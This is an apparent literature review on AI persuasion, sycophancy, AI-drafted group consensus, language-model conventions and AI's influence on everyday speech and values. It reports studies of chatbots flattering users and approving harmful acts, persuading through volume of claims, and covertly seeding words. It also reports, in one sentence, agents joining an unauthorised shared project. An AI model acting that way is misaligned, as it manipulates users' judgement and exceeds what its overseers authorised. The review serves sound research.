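| Best performers in an earlier persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them returned for coaching and practised against it. The coaching had little effect, if any.

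Slowing the AI down did make a difference. It normally wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Across all the persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and people seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false.

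Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations that they can't tell apart with their data. One is that someone who hears 37 claims is more likely to hear the one that matters to her, so the AI has given her a new consideration. Another is that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. She might then change her opinion without being able to repeat a single argument, and it would be hard to say that the AI had changed how she sees the issue.

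In the fourth experiment, people talked with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, or with one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Afterwards they could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who had talked with a canvasser gave about 7p more on average, and those who had talked with the AI gave about 21p more. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave larger amounts.

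This is good evidence that a chatbot can change what people do, but it does not show that the chatbot gave them a new want. In Davidson's terms, a reason for giving combines a want and a belief, and the chatbot may have changed only the belief. The researchers told the AI to explain what donations achieve, and someone who has always wanted sick children to get treatment may give more once she believes that 50p will help. The amounts were also small, and the money was a bonus that people did not have when the conversation began.

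In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their opinions, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, participants made a new decision about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it. Most of a single conversation's effect on people's opinions had therefore worn off within a year, but the effect might persist in someone who talks to such a system every day.

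Unlike the warnings about biased suggestions, telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them seems to help them resist it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 1,500 people. Labelling the chatbot as an AI made almost no difference to how persuasive it was. Telling people it was trying to persuade them reduced its persuasive effect by nearly seven points and made it seem less warm and more manipulative. People may find it easier to resist a chatbot they know is trying to persuade them than a biased suggestion for finishing their own sentence. But the two experiments used different tasks and warnings, so this is only a plausible explanation.

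### A system that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots approve of what the user has done or plans to do. They took the replies that clearly approved or disapproved, and calculated the share that approved. Earlier researchers had mostly measured how often a model agrees with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France.

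The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and report that the models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers picked only posts where the vote had gone against the poster, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these 2,000 posts. Another set described 6,560 harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models approved in 47 per cent of the replies that took a clear side, though a typical model took no clear side in most of its replies.

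To test the effects of such approval, the researchers asked 800 Americans to discuss a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. For half of them, the chatbot took their side about as often as commercial systems do. On a seven-point scale, these people ended up about one point more convinced that they had been in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being in a quarrel and read a single reply. When people wrote a message to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had read approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

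People with the approving chatbot trusted it more than the others trusted theirs, rated its replies as better, and rated their likelihood of coming back 13 per cent higher. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. In one of the experiments, the researchers told half the readers that a human had written the reply. Readers trusted the writer more when they thought it was a human rather than an AI, but the reply affected their judgement of the quarrel equally either way.

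These results come only from chatbots that approved or disapproved. None stayed neutral, because in practice people often took neutral replies as approval. So if two people start out equally sure and end up a point apart, the approving chatbot may have made one more certain, the disapproving one may have made the other less certain, or both. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses a design that could separate these effects. Each participant makes some decisions with no conversation, some after an ordinary chat, and some after a chat with a system instructed to make her feel confident in the way she is leaning.

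Cheng and colleagues also found that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view. This may be the most important finding for framing, because a user who never thinks of her sister's side of the argument does not have to reject it. The finding is about the chatbot's replies and does not show that users stopped thinking of the other person too, though the messages without apologies suggest that some did.

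### Systems that disagree or ask for reasons

If approval narrows people's attention, a chatbot that objects or asks for reasons might widen it. It could also give people practice at answering critics, and Westlund thinks self-government requires being ready to do so. So far, there is less evidence on such chatbots than on flattery, and most of it comes from classrooms and small trials.

Some of the better results come from teaching people to write arguments. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a study by Wang in which students writing in a second language used an AI assistant that could only ask questions. They improved more in using evidence and dealing with counterarguments than students who got ordinary comments from teachers and classmates, but not in stance. Evidence and counterarguments are considerations that people bring to a question, so measuring their use comes closer to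 measuring framing than surveying opinions does. But students know that teachers reward counterarguments and may add one without taking it seriously.

*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a course in research methods and statistics. The teachers set up an AI system to question students in the manner of Socrates, but the students did no better afterwards on a standard test of critical thinking. One semester may be too short to change how people reason on such a test. The students also most often used the system to confirm what they already thought, which may also explain the result. This suggests that a system's design does not determine the role it plays in a person's thinking.

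People sometimes appreciate a system that pushes back. *Critical Inker* (2026) describes a chatbot that asks writers about weak points in their essays. Only four people tried it. One said it let her think for herself. Another complained that it asked a question she had answered in her next few sentences, but admitted that arguing with it had made her develop her point. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people prepared for a discussion by talking with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or opposed them. Eight of those who talked with the opposing chatbot praised its logic and said it had helped them look at their opinions from outside. These remarks describe how people experienced the chatbots, and people can enjoy an argument without reasoning any better afterwards.

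In *Search or Chat?* (2026), people learned about a debated topic with either a search engine or a chatbot, then justified their opinions in writing. The two groups scored almost the same on how critically they reasoned, 2.85 and 2.82. People who already held strong opinions reasoned less critically and added fewer new arguments, though the paper presents this as a lead for later research. The chatbot was an ordinary one, not one built to disagree, so the result suggests only that replacing a list of links with a conversation does not by itself improve reasoning.

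It is even less certain whether people would keep using a system that disagrees with them. A student may put up with one because it is part of the course, and a paid participant can't switch to a more agreeable one. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more likely to say they would return to an approving chatbot, but each saw only one kind and answered after a single conversation or reply. Someone who learns that her chatbot praised a disastrous plan might come to value one that disagrees.

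### Whether anyone has measured a want

Researchers have measured stated opinions many times, with large samples and clear results. They have also measured a few choices, and the donation is the most convincing because it cost people money. The salary offers and the willingness to apologise were statements about what people would do. Evidence about which considerations people think relevant is mostly indirect, and comes from the arguments in an essay or the people a chatbot leaves out. None of these quite measures what somebody wants. A person can report a new opinion about fracking, for example, without wanting anything different for herself.

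A trial described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes closer to testing whether AI changes what people want, because it asked whom they would choose to confide in and lasted 28 days rather than 14 minutes. Participants had to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after, they said whether they would choose to talk to an AI, a human, or both about personal matters and in several other situations. The researchers report that the four weeks shifted these preferences even for people who had not chosen AI support. But everyone in the trial talked with the chatbot, and the researchers varied only the topic and whether people typed or spoke, so the trial can't show how preferences would have changed without it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a related change over several weeks. If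 talking to friends comes to feel like harder work, people may come to want less of it, even though no one has argued against it.

### From one person to a community

In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, calls biased suggestions "the subtlest of manipulations". The article adds that if many people use the same biased model, it could sway a whole population's position on a policy. That could well be true, but the experiments couldn't show it even with a larger sample.

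An experiment with one person and one AI system changes that person but not the people around her. Suppose that each of thirty warehouse workers will strike on Friday only if she expects at least twenty others to do so. A researcher gives one worker a chatbot that argues for the strike. She becomes more enthusiastic, but she still comes to work because she doesn't expect enough of the others to strike. The researcher could repeat this with each worker in turn and find no effect on attendance each time. If all thirty used the chatbot in the same week and talked about it at lunch, they might come to expect each other to strike, and all stay at home on Friday.

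The effect could also shrink or cancel out within a group. A worker who has moved half a point towards the strike goes back to people who know her, and one of them may point out that the chatbot was wrong about the law. Other workers may use a different company's system that leans against strikes. The average opinion might then stay the same, even though each worker's opinion had changed and the workers were further apart than before. Predicting which of these will happen requires knowing who talks to whom, how many systems they use, and whether those systems lean the same way.

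What a community wants can also differ from the average of its members' answers. A union may call a strike only after a vote, and a half-point shift in members' answers does not change the result if nobody's vote changes. Some aims also depend on a shared practice, as planting a coup-stick did, and a 14-minute conversation does not create or end such a practice.

Researchers also choose the questions in an experiment. They ask whether social media is good for society or whether Jennifer should get the job, and everyone answers in those terms. Over several years, a community might stop asking whether pay is fair and start asking how to live on it. A survey about fair pay could miss this change because it would briefly bring people back to the old question. To observe the change, researchers would have to let people talk to one another and note which questions they raise themselves.

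## Experiments with groups that include AI systems

Some experiments include AI systems in conversations with more than two participants, which is closer to how a workforce comes to want a strike. In the simplest ones, one person talks with several chatbots at once. In others, an AI system writes down what a group of people agrees on, or AI systems play a game in which all the players try to settle on the same words.

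### Several chatbots and one person

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether several chatbots that agree with one another persuade people better than one chatbot does. In the study, 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots, knowing that they were talking with AI. The chatbots supported each person's opinion on one topic and opposed it on the other. The researchers wrote the arguments in advance and used the same ones in the same order in all three conditions, so the conditions differed in how many chatbots presented them. A single chatbot made all the arguments, while chatbots in a group took turns.

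People who talked with three chatbots that disagreed with them moved about half a point towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale, while those who talked with one moved slightly away from it. Five chatbots were not reliably more persuasive than one. Song and colleagues think that disagreement from five chatbots may have felt like a threat to people's freedom and made them resist. That could be right, but each condition had only about thirty people, and the advantage of three chatbots appeared for video games but not for cars. When the chatbots agreed with them, people with five became more extreme in their opinions than people with three, but neither group differed reliably from those with one.

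Reports of social pressure rose more consistently with the number of chatbots. One person who faced a single chatbot mentioned feeling pressure to agree, compared with four who faced three chatbots and six who faced five. One person who faced five said it was "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Yet people who faced more chatbots did not score higher on a separate scale that measured whether they took the chatbots' opinions as evidence. This is sensible, since five copies of the same program do not provide independent evidence.

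The number of chatbots may not explain all of the pressure. A host chatbot named the other chatbots and said they agreed with one another, which made one participant briefly feel like an outsider. People in the five-chatbot condition were also about seven years younger on average than the other participants, and within that condition younger people tended to report more pressure.

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about 32 per cent of the time, but only about 5.5 per cent of the time if they had a single ally, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). Song and colleagues tested only unanimous groups, so their results do not show whether one dissenting chatbot would similarly reduce conformity.

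A later experiment, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), has a design that could show this. Each of 127 people stated an opinion and then discussed it over four rounds with three chatbots based on GPT-4o. In one condition, all three chatbots disagreed with the person throughout. In another, only one did. In the third, two chatbots agreed with the person at first, then switched sides one after the other. Everyone discussed a question of fact and a question of values. This helps to separate two reasons for giving way, because people may defer on a fact since the majority may know more, but on a question of values they may mostly want to fit in.

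Earlier experiments suggest that how much robots influence people depends on the task. According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people conform less to robots than to humans in simple tests of perception, but robots have more influence when people judge something uncertain, such as an emotion. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment by Kaneko and a colleague in which people watched a humanoid robot persuade another artificial agent. Watching this had a larger effect on how much they liked a topic than direct persuasion did. A single adviser could not have this effect, because it depends on seeing somebody else be persuaded.

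### A system that drafts what a group agrees on

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) gave an AI system a job similar to writing the motion for a strike vote. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that people who reasoned together under ideal conditions would come to agree.

Groups of about five British residents considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model turned these opinions into several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the top statements. The members ranked these themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and then ranked revised statements.

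To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 more groups and randomly chose one member of each to write a statement. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no better at including the minority's view. The mediators were amateurs, so a professional negotiator might have done better.

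Opinions also converged. The gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. The gap did not change in groups where people only read one another's opinions. So the convergence did not come just from learning what the others thought, and having a joint statement to consider seems to have mattered. Whether a machine wrote the statement may not have mattered much, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had won.

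These results concern which side people took, but another is more relevant to framing. In about 60 per cent of rounds, people said their view had not changed, and in two thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. So people must often have kept their opinion but preferred the machine's wording of it.

This is why some critics worry that a drafter decides how a group's agreement is framed. If thirty warehouse workers wrote about their pay, for example, the system might propose that the company help staff with budgeting. Nearly everyone could endorse this, including those who want to strike, but it doesn't mention a strike. The workers could object to the draft, and in the experiments people did prefer the statements that took account of their criticisms. But the workers would first have to notice what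 was missing. Because members rank whole statements instead of voting on each claim, they avoid the contradiction that the three judges ran into, but they can choose only among the combinations of claims that the drafter has written.

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the machine's statements leaned towards one side and found no sign that this explained how opinions moved. Their check would not detect framing, because a statement about the minimum wage can sit halfway between support and opposition while discussing only the costs to small firms. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Separate groups moved in the same direction on several questions. Support for reducing the number of prisoners, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The groups may have moved together on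 prisons because the same considerations persuade most people who think about the subject, or because the system framed it in the same way for every group.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several critics of the system, including Palomo Hernández, who argues that its designers built in a view of what deliberation is for when they decided what to optimise, which data to train on and how to combine people's rankings. *Agora* (2026) mentions a related worry, that using AI to summarise public opinion concentrates the power to interpret it. The person who chairs a meeting also has this power, but only over that meeting, whereas one system could draft statements for thousands of groups and leave the same thing out of all of them.

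Some of the system's developers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), accept in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of what the models write. They add that the election stage is easier to inspect, and that designers could change the counting rule to give minorities more weight. This would change whose opinions count but not how the issue is framed, because the rule only chooses among statements that a model has already written. People may also not want an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would facilitate, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The study did not test an actual system, so participants might feel differently after using one.

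### Conventions among language models

Groups also come to share words that nobody drafted for them, such as slang. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this process in groups made up entirely of language models.

In the basic version, 24 copies of one model played a game in random pairs. Each copy picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if its partner picked the same letter and losing points otherwise. It had a record of its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a larger population. Every population still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

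Some letters became the convention more often than expected by chance, even when single copies had shown no preference for them. In a test with only Q and M, copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 picked the two letters about equally often in their first and second games. By the third game they picked M about 56 per cent of the time, and this small lead grew with further play until M became the convention. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, because testing a model by itself would not reveal it.

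That is true of the usual test, in which the model has no history. But the model also reacted differently to two histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. A copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M next picked M 85 per cent of the time. After the swapped history, it picked Q only 45 per cent of the time. A researcher could have found this by giving both histories to a lone copy. So the group's preference did come from something in its members, though nobody would have found it by testing only their first choices.

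The researchers also planted copies that always played a different letter in populations that had already settled on one. The share needed to overturn the convention varied widely with the model and the letter. In one case, a single copy in a population of 48 (2 per cent) was enough, while another took a majority of 67 per cent. Experiments with people had put the threshold at about 25 per cent.

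Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that nobody can distinguish such results from data leakage, in which a model reproduces something from its training texts. The original researchers answer, in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), that this overlooks the collective bias and the tipping points. The objection is important for deciding whether the models invented anything. It matters less to the people who have to deal with the models, since they would face the same convention even if the models had partly reproduced it from a textbook.

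### People and models in the same group

*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an earlier experiment that mixed people with much simpler machines. Ten groups of people first settled on a name for something. The researchers then added bots that made up between 15 and 35 per cent of each group and kept proposing a different name. The bots had no reasons for proposing it and didn't adjust to anyone, so a machine doesn't have to be an agent to help overturn a convention.

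Language models can adjust to a partner, but not necessarily in a way that suits people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) gave two partners the same ten tangrams, which are figures made of simple geometric shapes. One partner described a figure and the other tried to pick it out. They swapped roles after each of 50 turns. Pairs of people soon developed short names based on what a figure looked like, such as an ice skater. Their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6, while their success rate rose from 81 to 93 per cent. Pairs of GPT-5 systems reached 99 per cent, but still used more than 50 words per description, with a lot of geometric detail. Mixed pairs succeeded 54 per cent of the time at first and reached only about 70 per cent.

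The mixed pairs had trouble partly because people proposed names that GPT-5 did not adopt. In a second experiment, the researchers instructed it to be brief and to say what the figures looked like. People could then no longer reliably tell that it was a machine, and the mixed pairs did somewhat better, but still much worse than pairs of people. A system can therefore sound like a person and still be poor at building shared terms with people.

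When an experiment pairs one person with one machine, the person can settle on terms only with the machine. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, used groups of 24, where people could also settle on terms with one another. In each of 40 rounds, the players paired off at random and each wrote an English sentence describing the same tangram. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. The human players, recruited from Chinese universities, earned more for higher scores. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AI players there were.

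| AI players | Human players | Similarity of the group's final sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | about 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.534 |
| 12 | 12 | about 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 |

The groups with 3 and 18 AI players ended up about equally united, but around very different vocabularies. The shared words included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with 3, while words like "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" dominated in the group with 18. In every group with at least 8 AI players, the people moved further towards the models' way of describing the figure than the models moved towards the people's. Yet the people in the group with 18 AI players agreed less with their group's final description than those in the group with 3 did with theirs.

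Chen and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the models. The AI players' first sentences were much more alike than the people's, and the AI players changed theirs less as the game went on. So a person who wanted a high score kept seeing the same kind of description, though no model ever argued for triangles. In another session with 8 AI players, the researchers used a smaller model whose wording varied more from round to round, and the group's final similarity was 0.725 instead of 0.534.

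These comparisons are weaker than they look because there were only enough players for one session at each share of AI players, so each row of the table describes a single group. Two all-human groups might differ as much if someone happened to write "rabbit" early in one of them. The contrast between rabbits and triangles is more secure because Jones and colleagues found much the same contrast with a different company's model.

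It is also unclear how far the six people in the last group changed their minds. They earned money by matching their partners' sentences, and they could write "triangle" while still seeing a rabbit. Their low agreement with the final description suggests that some of them did this. After the game, people in most groups said they were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it. People in the group with 18 AI players did not report this reluctance, but six people are too few to show why.

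### From adviser to member

If the warehouse worker consults a chatbot by herself, only she sees its answer unless she repeats it. When an AI system is a member of a group, everyone sees what it writes and whether the others go along with it. People may then treat its agreement as part of what the group thinks, even if it has not changed their own minds. The number of AI members also matters, because ten copies of one model in the workers' group chat may lean the same way without anyone arranging it. But people in a group, unlike a lone user, can also back each other up. Someone who wants to call the figure a rabbit will find it easier if another person has just done so.

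It is less clear how much of this is specific to AI. Any 18 players with a habit of describing figures by their parts might have led the other 6 to do the same. Chen and colleagues did not test a group in which people with that habit, such as draughtsmen, replaced the models. Nor did Song and colleagues test a condition in which three people made the chatbots' arguments. Without these comparisons, the results may only show what a like-minded bloc can do, though AI makes such blocs much easier to assemble.

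Another useful experiment would vary only the AI system's role. In some groups it would be a member, while in others each person would consult it privately and then meet the rest without it. If both kinds of group ended up using the same terms and making the same choices, the AI system's membership would add little to the effect of its advice.

The tasks are also very different from a decision about a strike. Players who earn money by matching each other don't much care which word they all end up using, while workers who have to agree on a demand care which one it is, and some would rather lose the vote than give up the one they want. The participation game that Kennedy and Phillips proposed would at least let the players argue. A better test of whether AI members change what people want would give each group real money to spend. Researchers would ask people beforehand how they would like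 to spend it, note which ideas the group took up, and ask each person again in private a few weeks later.

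## Observations of AI systems in everyday use

In the experiments, researchers chose the AI system, the topic and the length of the conversation. Outside the laboratory, people make these choices themselves, and some talk to a chatbot every day for months. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that over a billion people have adopted language models and that they use them most for writing, editing and generating ideas.

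The main drawback of observing these people is the lack of a comparison group. ChatGPT became available to the public all at once in November 2022, so nobody can study the same population without it. People who ask a chatbot about their marriage also differ from people who don't, probably in ways that affect the marriage.

### Handing over a judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The conversations came from the company's records, and its models classified them. Outsiders can reuse the instructions the researchers gave those models but can't check the results against the same conversations.

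Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about her situation, makes value judgements that aren't true to her own values, or acts against those values. By "values" they mean lasting principles, not passing preferences. Suppose she has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might leave the facts alone but press her into thinking that jobs matter more than wildlife, which is contrary to her own values. Or she might know what she thinks but let the chatbot write her public comment, which then argues for a different position.

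This definition concerns whose values a person acts on and how well she understands her situation, not whether she can act at all. Sharma and colleagues say that someone can act effectively on values that aren't authentically hers. The definition also assumes that she already has values to check a new judgement against. That is reasonable for a woman who has loved forests for years, but less helpful for someone still working out what she cares about, or for the women in Andhra Pradesh, who learned in meetings to demand clean water.

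A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could have one of these effects. A doctor has similar potential with a patient, because she controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, but she may use that power well. The scale for each kind of potential was none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, for example, a user occasionally asking for Claude's opinion counts as mild, and a user saying she trusts only its ethical guidance counts as severe.

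A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations in which the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. On a test set, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would miss only the severe cases. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

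| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, a figure OpenAI's chief executive gave in October 2025. At the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carried a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. It was very low in conversations about software development, which came up in about 40 per cent of the conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

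When beliefs were at stake, Claude more often confirmed what users already suspected than made things up, which it seldom did. These suspicions were frequently about what another person was thinking. Users also asked for verdicts on partners and relatives, and Claude called some of these people "toxic" or "narcissistic". Other users had Claude write entire messages to people they were dating or to their families, and appeared to send them unchanged. As Anthropic points out, these users were not passively manipulated, since they asked for the help and rarely objected to it. However, a user who asks whether her boyfriend is lying is not asking for a guess stated with confidence.

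Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in about 1 in 5,600, a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some people sent a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say something like "it wasn't me". They looked back at what they had done and rejected it as not their own, which is much like applying Christman's test.

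In that week's conversations, the researchers found no user whose value judgements Claude had demonstrably distorted. But they could detect such a distortion only if the user noticed it and said so in the same conversation. Someone who had completely adopted a chatbot's view of what matters would see nothing wrong, so the study is worst at detecting the change most relevant to whether AI shapes what people want.

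The study also doesn't compare Claude with the advisers people would otherwise have had. A woman who asks Claude whether her boyfriend is manipulating her might have asked her sister, who might have said yes on less evidence. About 1 in 300 conversations had signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and disempowerment potential was more common in those conversations. But a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him may have thought so long before he opened the chat. Claude's agreement could still make him surer of it, but measuring by how much would require a comparison with similar men who got a different answer.

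AI agents also take up one another's projects. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised shared project during a test in July 2026.

### A rising trend and good ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend using over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

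Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, around that time. But the increase took several months, and a new model alone should have had an almost immediate effect. Conversations about risky subjects also became more common, but the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or people may have sent fewer complaints about basic mistakes as the models made fewer of them, so emotional conversations made up a larger share of what they sent. The researchers can't say which explanation is right.

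Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds. They did so less often than average when there were signs that they had actually acted against their values or accepted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. But users who had come to believe something false gave a thumbs up more often than average, presumably because they still believed it.

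This fits the experiments in which people preferred a sycophantic chatbot, but it is weaker evidence. These users were not offered a second answer to the same question, and people who want a verdict may just rate more generously. Companies have often trained models on what people prefer, so the researchers also tested a program that scores replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 invented conversations, picking the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. A company that wants fewer of them would apparently have to train for that specifically.

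### Words that ChatGPT favours

A chatbot can also influence people who never ask it for a verdict, because they may pick up its vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for this influence in recorded speech. They first had several OpenAI models edit human-written texts, and noted which words the models used more than the people had. "Delve" came near the top, along with words such as "showcase" and "intricacies".

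A person who says "delve" in an unscripted conversation has to produce the word herself, whereas a chatbot may have written it in an essay or an email. In 2026 the researchers enlarged the study to 737,083 hours of podcasts, from which they had removed most of the scripted talk.

Without a comparison group, the researchers had to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out. They combined words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, choosing the mix whose use before the release most closely matched the ups and downs of "delve". Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent higher than this mix predicted. The rise was about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts, but only 9 per cent in a sample that wasn't limited to any category. Sports podcasts had a slight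 fall.

Words also come into fashion without AI. To check for this, Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and found no similar rise. The increase was also largest for the words ChatGPT favours most, which would be unlikely if ordinary fashion were the cause. Of the 36 words it favours most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, but the rise was clear for only 13.

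*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) is more cautious. It reports a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, smaller than the rise in writing, and acknowledges that there is no way to observe how speech would have changed without AI. Models may overuse words that were already becoming popular, and so speed up an existing change. To settle the matter, researchers would have to follow individual speakers over time and record how much AI-generated language each encountered. The tests with earlier dates make a long-standing trend a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out another cause that began at about the same time as ChatGPT.

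An experiment by Yakura and colleagues with 496 people doesn't have this problem. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to use one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, people described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about its vocabulary. People pick up words from human partners to a similar extent, so the mechanism is not peculiar to AI, but millions of people can talk to the same chatbot, and they don't usually share a human partner.

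Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the level the researchers would have expected without ChatGPT. By then people had started to recognise the word as a sign of AI, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous" attracted less attention and remained more common than before. If speakers were deliberately avoiding "delve", they resisted AI influence better than the people in the autocomplete experiments, who were influenced despite a warning. But it is easier to avoid a word than to notice which side of an argument has come to mind first.

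Words like "delve" are useful to researchers mainly because they are easy to trace. Saying "delve" instead of "explore" doesn't change how someone sees the subject. A change from "low wages" to "poor budgeting" would matter far more to the warehouse workers, but people have long argued in both terms, so it would be much harder to attribute to a chatbot.

### Whether people write and argue more alike

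Many people now write with the same few systems, so their writing may become more alike. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. By September 2024, models had modified an estimated 22 per cent of the text in computer science papers. Both figures have probably risen since.

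So far, the evidence that style has converged is stronger than the evidence that ideas have. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a study of 880,000 texts in which the style became simpler and more uniform while the core content stayed the same. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that scientific papers contain fewer traces of their authors' native languages than they used to. To see whether AI could be responsible, the researchers had a model rewrite the abstracts, and the traces weakened even more than they had over time. This makes AI a plausible cause, but not every author uses it, and few let it rewrite a whole abstract.

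Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found something similar in computer code. He compared programs submitted to contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. He compared only entries to the same contest, so a change in the kinds of problems set could not make the programs look more alike. The entries became more similar in their wording, but he found no sign that contestants were converging on the same approach. More contestants also began to use 42 wherever a program needed an arbitrary starting number. Programmers had long done this as a joke, after a Douglas Adams novel in which 42 is the answer to everything, so AI seems to have strengthened an old custom.

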